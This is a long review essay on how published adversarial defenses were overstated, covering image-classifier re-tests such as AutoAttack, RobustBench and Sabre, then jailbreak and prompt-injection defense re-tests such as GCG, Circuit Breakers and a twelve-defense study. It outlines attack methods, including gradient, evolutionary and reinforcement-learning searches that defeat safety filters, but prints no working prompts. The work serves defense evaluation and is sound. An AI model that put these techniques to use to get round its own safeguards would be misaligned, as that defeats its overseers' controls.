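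Their attack on an ensemble, a group of networks trained to differ from one another, shows that small corrections to an evaluation were sometimes enough to change its result. They used the designers' own evaluation code and trained weights. The designers had run PGD for ten steps and reported 48% accuracy at a small perturbation limit of 0.01. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 250 then cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack from three starting points cut it to 7%. They then switched to a different attack, which starts with a heavily altered picture and moves back toward the original. After several repetitions, this attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

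All thirteen teams had published their source code or supplied it on request, and reading it exposed errors that the papers did not reveal. The paper on Mixup inference described its adaptive attack in two incompatible ways, and the code showed that the designers had used the weaker one. Another team wrote its own version of PGD without the sign function, so its steps could become extremely small whenever the classifier was confident. Readers could not have spotted the difference because the paper never defined PGD. The speech defense's designers tried an attack very close to the right one, but it failed. They did not release the code for that attack, so Tramèr and colleagues could only guess why it failed.

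### Selection and cause

Together, the three studies weakened 30 of 32 methods, but this is not the rate of overclaiming among all defenses, because each study sampled differently and the 2017 count includes detectors that remained slightly useful. The 2018 study comes closest to a true rate because it covered every defense of one kind at one conference, though it excluded defenses with proofs and a paper that claimed only black-box robustness. Tramèr and colleagues chose some defenses because they looked strong and at least one because it resembled defenses already broken, so their sample could be biased in either direction. Still, the three studies make it hard to believe that overclaiming was rare among defenses that had passed review at good conferences.

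A defense that fails against a white-box attacker, who can see everything, might still be useful against an attacker with less access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines this possibility for nine defenses.

The studies give weaker evidence that public code caused the corrections. Carlini and Wagner used rebuilt versions to break most of the ten methods they tested, so the defenders' code was not strictly necessary, though it probably saved labor and made the results harder to dispute. None of the studies compared testers who had the code with similar testers who did not. Carlini also worked on all three teams, so his skill and persistence could account for much of what they found.

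The testers' own code was mainly useful to later defenders. By 2020, BPDA and Expectation over Transformation had been public, with code, for about two years. ME-Net's designers used BPDA in their own tests but still overstated its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that defenders commonly reused an adaptive attack made for an older defense without changing it to fit their own. They suspected that earlier papers had contributed to this by usually showing only the attack that finally worked, not how the testers had found it. They therefore published their failed attempts and early guesses along with their code. They also warned against copying the attacks as templates or relying on automated suites such as AutoAttack, since for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

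## Did public attack suites curb overclaiming for image classifiers?

In 2020, the same year that Tramèr and colleagues warned against relying on automated suites, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a suite that soon became the usual test for image classifiers. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they found that even defenders who tried to follow the published testing guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the need to tune the attacks by hand for every new defense. AutoAttack leaves the user almost nothing to adjust.

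### Four attacks and one score

With ordinary PGD, a badly chosen step size makes the attack stall. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step size twice the limit on changes to the image and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far.

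PGD can also fail because of the loss it tries to raise. A classifier gives each label a score, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes almost flat when the correct label's score is far above the others. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero. A defender can cause this by accident, since multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's decisions but can leave PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

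DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels in the fraction. The loss is positive only when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one.

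AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with each loss, aiming the DLR version at up to nine wrong labels in turn. It also runs two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that produces a wrong label. Square Attack is a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. On one CIFAR-10 defense, Auto-PGD left 89.5% accuracy with cross-entropy but 0% with the DLR loss, so a tester using only cross-entropy, the usual loss, would have called the defense excellent. On another defense, the four attacks separately left 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% accuracy, but the combined score was 18.5% because they broke partly different images. The originally reported accuracy was 52.4%.

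### What the suite found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers at leading conferences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The shortfall exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. The exception scored 0.03 percentage points above its reported figure, and its designers had run PGD with 180 restarts. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was also below all nine figures reported for randomized defenses, by more than 10 points in seven cases, although Croce and Hein had to change some of the suite's settings for these defenses.

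Not every shortfall was a serious overclaim. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up in the 2018 re-test, dropped three points to 44.0%. Some designers had measured accuracy on only part of the test images, which could account for small differences, but the 13 large drops are harder to excuse.

This is better evidence for public attack code than the three earlier re-tests, because the testers ran one program with the same settings on all 49 models instead of studying each defense and designing an attack for it. Anyone who could load the models could therefore have found the 13 large overclaims. But the testers needed the models or the code to train them, and several designers did not reply or could not supply either.

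Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. They wanted it to be the minimum test for any new defense.

### RobustBench and its second column

Comparing defenses was still laborious, since each paper used its own tests. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every submitted model, independently of the model's designers. By late 2021 it held more than 120 evaluations. A shared library also stored the checkpoints of more than 80 models, so a researcher could load one with two lines of code and try a new attack on it.

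To enter the leaderboard, a defense must generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Defenses that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust, and each needs its own adaptive attack. The organizers preferred a smaller leaderboard with reliable figures to an open one. Designers must also publish a paper and share their checkpoint with the organizers, though not necessarily with the public. The organizers may list a model temporarily based on its designers' own AutoAttack run, but they mark it "unverified" and can remove it.

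The leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy measured under any valid attack. Outsiders can submit attacks that lower it. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, as it did for the defense that scored 18.5%. Square Attack had lowered that model's accuracy much more than the three white-box attacks had, which suggested gradient masking. When the organizers ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks.

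An earlier project, RobustML, collected defenders' claims and relied entirely on volunteers to attack them. According to the RobustBench team, volunteers attacked too rarely to keep RobustML current. An automatic baseline solves that problem, and the checkpoints make it easier for volunteers to run attacks.

Better automated suites followed. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduced AutoAE, a program that chooses the attacks itself. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. Liu and colleagues built two suites this way, each on a single adversarially trained model, and ran them unchanged on 45 of the top RobustBench defenses. In 29 cases they set a new record for the lowest known accuracy under attack. Any improvement counted as a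 record, however small, so this does not mean that 29 defenses had been overclaimed. They also proved that their method comes within a constant factor of the best suite that can be assembled from the same pool of attacks, but a stronger attack could exist outside that pool.

### Passing the symptom checklist

Defenders could also test for gradient masking themselves. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of it and warned that the list might not cover every case, but many defenders began to treat the absence of all five as proof that their defense did not rely on masking.

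Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network in amounts learned during training. Its designers had reported none of the five symptoms. Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a limit of 4/255. Under a 10-step PGD attack, adversarial training alone gave 50.9% accuracy, and adding the noise raised this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network scored only 44.5%, so the noise had made it less robust. The researchers recommend adding this averaged attack to the checklist, but say that even the longer list may miss some cases.

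### Defenses that change while they classify

The largest group of defenses broken later do extra work on each image as it arrives. Some "purify" the image by trying to remove whatever an attacker added, and others adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of these defenses and found that all nine papers had overstated robustness. In four cases accuracy fell by more than half. Four of the defenses weakened the classifier they were supposed to protect, and one took 518 times as long to classify an image as the classifier alone.

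Two of the overclaims came partly from a default setting in AutoAttack. The defenders ran AutoAttack on the underlying classifiers and then fed the resulting images to the full defenses, which is a reasonable way to check whether attacks transfer. But by default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever its attack fails. The underlying classifiers were already robust, so most of the "attacked" images were unmodified. A defender who did not know about this default would have measured little more than accuracy on clean images.

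Purifiers that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into pictures, looked more promising. The best known, DiffPure, adds a little noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the generator to remove the noise. Its designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). The attack needs a gradient through the whole denoising process, which takes too much memory to compute directly, so the designers estimated it with a numerical solver.

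Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the solver's errors were making the defense look stronger than it was. They approximated the denoising with fewer, larger steps so that they could compute a gradient directly. With this gradient, AutoAttack left 63.6% accuracy. Ordinary PGD with averaging over random draws was simpler but much stronger, leaving 46.8%. Lee and Kim recommend it over AutoAttack for this kind of defense.

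The table compares the two kinds of test for five defenses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures in each row come from the same team.

| Defense | Accuracy left by AutoAttack | Accuracy left by an attack suited to the defense | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, which adds a stabilizing calculation near the end of the network | 60.9% | 52.2% | Croce, Gowal and colleagues |
| Purification by "natural supervision" | 67.0% | 58.4% | Croce, Gowal and colleagues |
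| ADP, a purifier similar to a diffusion model | 59.5% | 33.5% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure | 63.6% | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 61.8% | 10.9% | Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) |

The first two AutoAttack figures come from images made for the underlying classifier and are inflated by the default described above. Those two classifiers scored 53.9% and 59.4% without the defense, slightly better than with the defense.

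### Sabre, broken four times

Four years after AutoAttack's release, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of an image before classifying it. Based on tests that included AutoAttack, its designers, Diallo and Patras, claimed that the best attacks succeeded only 11% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense.

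Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the evaluation code for the Sabre defense used BPDA, which disabled the attack by replacing an already good gradient with a poor approximation. After Carlini changed one line to remove BPDA, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

The designers accepted this result and revised the code three times, using components that their paper had not described. Each time, Carlini found another one-line change that defeated the new version. The first revision rounded the image with a function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. The second rounded it in a way that made the gradient exactly zero. On the third, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%. The designers did not confirm the last result, although he offered them the altered images.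 Each revision stopped the previous attack, though perhaps not by design, but none made the defense robust.

Carlini and Sabre's designers disagreed partly over what "adaptive" meant. The paper claimed robustness to adaptive attacks, by which the designers meant attacks that pick the best of several fixed methods for each image, as AutoAttack does. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. AutoAttack's creators describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks, so the designers misread the term, a mistake that a ready-made suite makes easy.

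Reviewers could have caught the problem without running any code. The Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy at a limit that lets the attacker turn any picture gray. The language model GPT-4 identified this flaw when Carlini gave it a checklist and a picture of the results. Sabre was also the second defense with a visibly flawed evaluation that the conference had accepted in two years.

Sabre's failure is weak evidence for releasing more attack code. Strong attacks and detailed guidelines were already freely available, and Sabre's designers misused or ignored them. The correction was possible because the designers had published their own code.

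### An attack with its own bug

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with the predictions of several layers of the network. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 labels. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang and colleagues trained the defense from its official code and measured 61.8% and 47.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

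They then improved the attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 500 steps left accuracy at 54.0%. The defense combines its layers' predictions with an unusual rule that masks the gradient, so they prepared the images on a copy that used a plain average instead, and accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. Their best attacks together left accuracy at 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. All of these techniques were already public.

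The first version of their report wrongly claimed a complete break. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, tried to reproduce the attack and could not. He then read the attackers' private code and found that each round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. The permitted change therefore grew by 8/255 every round, reaching 160/255 after twenty, which visibly ruined the pictures. The attackers acknowledged the mistake within days, corrected the report and thanked him.

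A measured success rate is a lower bound on the worst case only if every attack obeys the rules. These attacks did not, so a very experienced team published a figure that was too harsh on the defense. Fort found the error by reading the attack code, which is a reason to let defenders see it, though private access was enough here. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. Publishing those images would let anyone run the same check.

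Fort still disputes part of the corrected conclusion. He reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense, though this is still far below the 48% that the defense had claimed. He also argues that some successful attacks are not failures, because the altered picture actually looks like something else. When he showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house and a short list of labels, most of them chose "road", as the model had.

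### Whether overclaims became rarer

None of these studies counts overclaims among similar defenses before and after 2020. Croce and Hein found shortfalls in 48 of 49 models. Croce, Gowal and colleagues found them in nine of nine, but those nine were all of a type that AutoAttack does not handle well, so a comparison of the two shares would reflect the samples more than the trend.

The best sign of improvement comes from the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard, where the AutoAttack score and the best known accuracy differed by at most 0.06 points for each of the top three CIFAR-10 models. The models' designers had run AutoAttack with a further attack and reported the lower figure themselves. The year before, shortfalls of several points were common even among good defenses. But three models from two papers are a small sample, and AutoAttack may not deserve all the credit, because the 2019 testing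 guidelines and the re-tests had already put pressure on defenders to test more thoroughly.

The later overclaims mostly involved defenses that the suite was not suited to test. DiffPure and Ensemble everything everywhere are randomized, and the test-time defenses run iterative procedures as they classify, so RobustBench's entry rules would exclude nearly all of them. AutoAttack warns users when a model breaks these rules. The suite probably curbed overclaiming for ordinary, deterministic classifiers, where running it takes little skill and anyone can check the result. For unusual defenses, it may have made overclaiming worse by giving designers a respected score to quote from a test that did not suit their defenses.

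This would also explain why the suite could succeed without keeping any attack secret. The re-tests gave no sign that designers had trained their models to beat AutoAttack. The defenses that passed it and later failed did so because they hid their gradients or acted at random, both known problems since 2018.

*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind, but criticizes its leaderboard for listing only models built to be robust. Readers therefore cannot see how much accuracy on ordinary images a defense gives up compared with an undefended model. *VanillaBench* finds that this loss has shrunk in recent models but remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

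Researchers are also still breaking purifiers. *TARO* (2026) reports that the DiffBreak attack reduces the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, though DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes to the image that exceed the usual limit on each pixel. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) examines attacks on images shown to AI agents. Compressing the image left 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. Similar purifiers now exist for text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has published an adaptive attack that breaks either of the two main ones, but describes such an attack as straightforward to build.

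## Outside re-tests of jailbreak defenses, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which gave researchers an automated attack on language models that resembled PGD. GCG is a white-box search that uses a model's gradients to look for a short string that makes a compliant answer more likely when added to a forbidden request. An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but tokens of text can only be replaced whole. The gradient therefore only suggests which replacements to try, and the program has to test them with a great many queries.

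GCG soon became the default test. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attribute this partly to transfer, meaning that strings found on an open model can also work on models the attacker can only query. Defenders usually ran GCG unchanged. Its strings tend to be gibberish, as Rando and colleagues note, so a filter that rejects improbable text scores very well against it. Such a filter does little against attackers who search for fluent text, so a good score against GCG could show only that the defense detects GCG's strings.

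GCG's public code did not give a stable score either, so two teams can run it on the same model and honestly report quite different figures. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran it on one of Meta's small open-weight Llama models in six reasonable setups. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time in the five setups that sent the model a standing instruction before each request, and 47% of the time in the sixth, which left that instruction out. The researchers also found that widely used versions of the code often failed to exclude strings that no user could type. In a test on an older Llama model, mishandling one invisible space character cut the attack's success rate by 28%.

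### Withheld prompts, closed code and changing models

By 2024 there were many jailbreak attacks, but outsiders could repeat few of the results. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) attributed this to researchers who withheld the prompts their attacks had produced, used closed code, or attacked commercial models that kept changing. Public collections had also disappeared, because websites where users shared jailbreaks had gone offline.

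JailbreakBench responded with a public store of attack records, which it calls artifacts. Each includes the attack's prompts, settings and number of queries, along with the model's responses and the verdict on each response. Researchers can use these records to check a claimed success rate without running the attack. The project also includes 100 forbidden requests and 100 harmless requests on matching topics, so that a defense cannot score well by refusing everything. Within two months, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, had begun using the artifacts, the scoring prompt or the list of requests.

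HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, collected working implementations of many attacks and defenses in one place. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, standardized the scoring but deliberately left the attack code to the tester, because Chao and colleagues expected attacks to differ from defense to defense. They warn that prompts made for undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate.

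Neither project became the standard test that AutoAttack is for image classifiers. According to Beyer and colleagues, many researchers still build new attacks in their own code because they find the shared toolboxes inflexible, unreliable and too complicated. Universities and journals also give little credit for maintaining such software. Keeping code usable takes more work than publishing it, and the argument for public attack code depends on someone doing both.

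### The circuit-breaker re-test

Zou was also the lead author of one of the best-known defenses, Circuit Breakers (2024). It trains a model to divert its internal activity when that activity starts to resemble the production of harmful text, to prevent a harmful answer. The paper's own tests included an embedding-space attack, which alters the numbers that represent the words inside the model rather than the words themselves.

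Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler re-tested the defense with the same type of attack its designers had used. Derya and Sunar report that three changes to the attack were enough to reach a 100% success rate on both released models. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues nearly broke an ensemble of image classifiers in 2020, mostly by changing the attack's settings. An embedding-space attacker has to run the model, so the re-test was possible only because the designers had released the weights.

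The re-test attacked Circuit Breakers by altering embeddings, which no chat window accepts, so it did not show that someone typing ordinary text could break the defense. The next year, Nasr and colleagues showed this was possible with a text attack that succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried.

### Twelve defenses and four ways to attack

The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues is the largest outside re-test of language-model defenses so far. It covers twelve well-known defenses that work in four different ways:

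- **Prompting defenses** add instructions or markers to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO uses an automated search to find a protective instruction.
- **Training defenses** (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks.
- **Filters** (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are safeguard classifiers that screen text around the model.
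- **Secret-knowledge defenses** (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

For each defense, the team chose whichever of its attacks it thought most likely to work. Its gradient search was GCG, which it used only on RPO because it considers gradient attacks on text unreliable. The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to attack the defended system. In each session, the model proposes an input, receives the system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 sessions for each test case, and training adjusts its weights toward whatever scored well. Against Data Sentinel, this attack scored badly at first, found a few inputs that partly worked, and then improved very quickly.

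The third program is an evolutionary search that keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite some of them. A second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the program stops after 800 queries to the target. The team also ran a contest in which people attacked several of the defenses.

The table compares the adaptive attack results with weaker ones. Most of the weaker figures come from a static attack that Nasr and colleagues ran, while those marked "reported" come from the defense's designers. A dash means the study gives the weaker result only in its summary chart.

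| Defense | Type | Static or reported success rate | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | — | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | — | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | — | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 2% (reported) | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
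| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | near zero (reported) | over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the filters and MELON are for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. For Data Sentinel, the last column gives the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as an undefended model's.

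### What the twelve results do and do not establish

The scores come from four different benchmarks, so readers cannot use them to rank the defenses. Eight defenses were tested on AgentDojo, in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested on harmful requests from HarmBench, and StruQ and Data Sentinel were each tested on the benchmark that its designers had used.

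The study tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks. Its other ten results concern prompt injection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes the study as extending earlier results to jailbreak defenses, with success rates above 90% against all twelve. Both claims are overstated, since only two of the twelve defenses faced jailbreaks and the attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard. The earlier results came from a 2025 study by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight prompt-injection defenses they tested. The evidence that published defenses fail adaptive tests is thus strong for prompt injection and much thinner for jailbreaks, though both jailbreak defenses in the twelve-defense study failed almost completely.

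The study's often-quoted contrast between near-zero and near-total attack success rates is sharper for some defenses than for others. With no defense, the static attack succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting lowered that rate to 28% and PromptGuard to 26%, so neither did much even against the static attack. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign had stopped nearly all static attacks but collapsed against the newer ones.

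PIGuard was the most resistant of the twelve, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with about 74% without a defense. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would remain even this resistant if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break, so a 96% success rate does not show how many real attackers could achieve it. Still, the evolutionary search needed fewer queries than that assumption might suggest. When it succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, it found its first working input after a median of 37 queries, and its progress usually leveled off after 100 to 200, though each attempt called a large commercial model to propose new inputs. The assumption about access was more generous to the attacker. Against the filters, the search received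 the classifier's confidence score as well as its decision, while an outsider might see only that the system had blocked the input.

As in the image re-tests, the testers were unusually skilled, and Carlini was again among them. He and Nasr had also helped create GCG. The study shows what such people can do with existing ideas, but not how well a typical defender would do with the same methods.

### A zero that the defense did not earn

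The study's own data show how a public test can mislead when nobody adapts it. The static attack also succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, when PromptGuard protected it. But it also succeeded 0% of the time when the model had no defense, and with all seven defenses the team paired with it. The attack was too weak to break that model, so its results could not distinguish a useful defense from a useless one.

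The evolutionary search succeeded against the undefended GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time. The rate was still 75% with PromptGuard and rose to 81% with Protect AI Detector. It fell to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Those two defenses seem to have helped, although Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches at once would raise the rates. The search had no restarts, and its results vary a good deal from run to run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

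The choice of protected model also affects how well a defense appears to work. With Spotlighting, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% on Meta-SecAlign, which already resists such attacks. Reporting only the second figure would credit Spotlighting with resistance that came from the model's training. Any evaluator can guard against this by running the same attack on the unprotected model and reporting the success rates with and without the defense.

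### An argument for public tools without the tools

In their ethics statement, Nasr and colleagues call for public evaluation tools so that defenders don't get a false sense of security, but their paper doesn't link to code for its own attacks. It does describe the attacks in some detail, report settings and include examples of inputs that worked.

GCG's code is public, and the evolutionary search builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source program for improving text or code. The reinforcement-learning attack is harder to rebuild because it uses a closed-source attacking model without safety training. Even with the team's scripts, an outsider would have to substitute another model and might get weaker results.

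The paper has since appeared in the program of the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, but this does not show that its code was released. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) lets authors withhold artifacts if they explain why, for example to keep attackers from using a method before defenses are in place. In early June 2026, the website secartifacts did not include the paper in its list of the symposium's artifacts. That list may have been incomplete, because final versions from the second submission round were not due until June 11. The evidence suggests that the team had not released its code by early June, though a later release is possible.

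If the code did stay private, the study weakens the strongest version of the case for public attack code. A closed group of experts, most of them employed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed that the claims made for the twelve defenses were wrong, using methods that outsiders can read about but not simply run. Anyone who can run one of the defenses can still check the printed examples of working inputs by trying them on it.

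The study also suggests that this code would be unusually useful to defenders. Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2020 that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, and the filters and MELON did need some tailoring. But the evolutionary search used the same basic settings throughout, and its designers doubt that the exact choice of algorithm matters much. With the code, a defender could have run a fairly strong test with little effort, as AutoAttack allowed for images. The code would also help someone attack real email and calendar agents. The ethics statement does not explain why publishing methods is necessary while publishing code is not.

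### Why there is no AutoAttack for text

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* that AutoAttack and similar standard attacks largely solved the evaluation of image classifiers, but that jailbreak testing still has no equivalent. They think an equivalent would be much harder to design because it would have to work through black-box access and against any combination of defenses.

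Jailbreak defenses are hard to evaluate partly because researchers haven't agreed on which attacks count. AutoAttack limits how much an image can be changed, for example to 8/255, so every defense on a leaderboard faces the same set of permitted changes. Withstanding attacks within that limit was never a full definition of safety, but any robust classifier had to do it, and the shared limit let researchers compare methods. Attacks on language models have no such limit, but Rando and colleagues note that some successes are meaningless, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just typed. Attackers who have the weights can also retrain the model or delete parts of it. Retraining an image classifier to fail gains an attacker nothing, but someone who wants forbidden instructions from a language model doesn't care whether it still works well afterward.

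Jailbreak tests are also harder to score than tests of image classifiers, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 exchanges. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The best judge, an open Llama model with 70 billion weights, matched the majority view 90.7% of the time. A method from the original GCG paper, which searches the answer for certain phrases, matched it only 56.0% of the time.

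These errors can change a result completely. If s is the true share of successful attempts, m the share of real jailbreaks that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as jailbreaks, then

reported rate = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

If an attack truly succeeds half the time, the 70-billion-weight Llama judge, which missed 5.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly counted 11.6% of harmless answers, would give a success rate of 53%. Llama Guard, a model built to screen unsafe text, missed 60.9% and wrongly counted 9.0%, so it would give 24%. The phrase search missed 9.1% and wrongly counted 64.2%, so it would give 78%. These figures assume that each judge makes errors at the same rate on new material, which is unlikely to hold exactly, but they show how two honest teams could differ by 54 points on the same attack. Public attack code would not reduce that gap unless both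 teams also used the same judge.

Automated searches make judging errors worse because they favor whatever scores highly. In the attack on StruQ, the attacking model raised its score with a trick that exploited a general quirk of language models and revealed little about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Rando and colleagues point out that judges can also miss successful attacks, because an input that fools the model may fool the judge too.

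Small samples add statistical noise. The usual lists contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some researchers test on as few as 40. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, and that range accounts only for chance in the choice of requests. They add that some key results in a paper from a leading laboratory would have been inconclusive on public lists alone, which gives well-funded private testers an advantage.

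People are still often the best attackers of language models. In image classification, simple programs such as PGD beat any human, so releasing a program meant releasing the strongest attack. Nasr and colleagues regard that as the exception. In most of computer security, experts use automated tools but devise new attacks themselves, except where the task is a simple search such as guessing passwords. In their own study, the human contestants together outperformed the evolutionary search. A released program therefore represents less of the real threat to language models than it did to image classifiers.

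### Re-tests in 2026

JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. It measures one signal for harmful content and another for jailbreaking, and it flags an input only if both are high. Its designers reported that GCG attacks succeeded 0% of the time on a small Llama model, even when they changed GCG to target the defense. The detector must be given the type of attack in advance, information that few real defenders have.

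Derya and Sunar tried three successive versions of the attack. Simple changes did not beat the defense consistently. The third version, which kept only one of the two signals low, had an average success rate of 46.2% across five configurations and a best of 53.4%. Against the part of JBShield that alters the model's activity, its best success rate was 30.7%. JBShield was therefore weaker than claimed but still offered some protection. The designers had not published code for their own adaptive attack, so outsiders could not check whether it had failed because of an error or a weak approach. For several of the image defenses in 2020, outsiders had answered that question by reading the attack code.

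Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement detector. It compares activity at several layers and text positions with the patterns for ordinary and plainly harmful requests, and flags inputs that fit neither. It separated their JBShield attack from other inputs almost perfectly, but this was a static test because the attack was not designed against the new defense. They then attacked the detector themselves with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. That is a much better test than most defenders run, but JBShield's designers had also run their own adaptive attack and reported 0%. Derya and Sunar promise to release their code after peer review, which will let outsiders look for a stronger attack.

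Most other comparisons in 2025 and 2026 ran many existing attacks against many defenses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites one with 19 attacks and 9 defenses and another with 9 of each, and both concluded that no defense was best everywhere. *CASCADE* tests combinations of defenses, which earlier work had neglected. It selects the attacks that do best against the undefended target models, then runs them against the defenses with the same number of queries. This is a fair way to compare defenses, and it can show a buyer which combination stops known attacks most cheaply. But the best attacks on an undefended model may not be the best against a given defense, so the scores are only a lower bound on an adaptive attacker's success.

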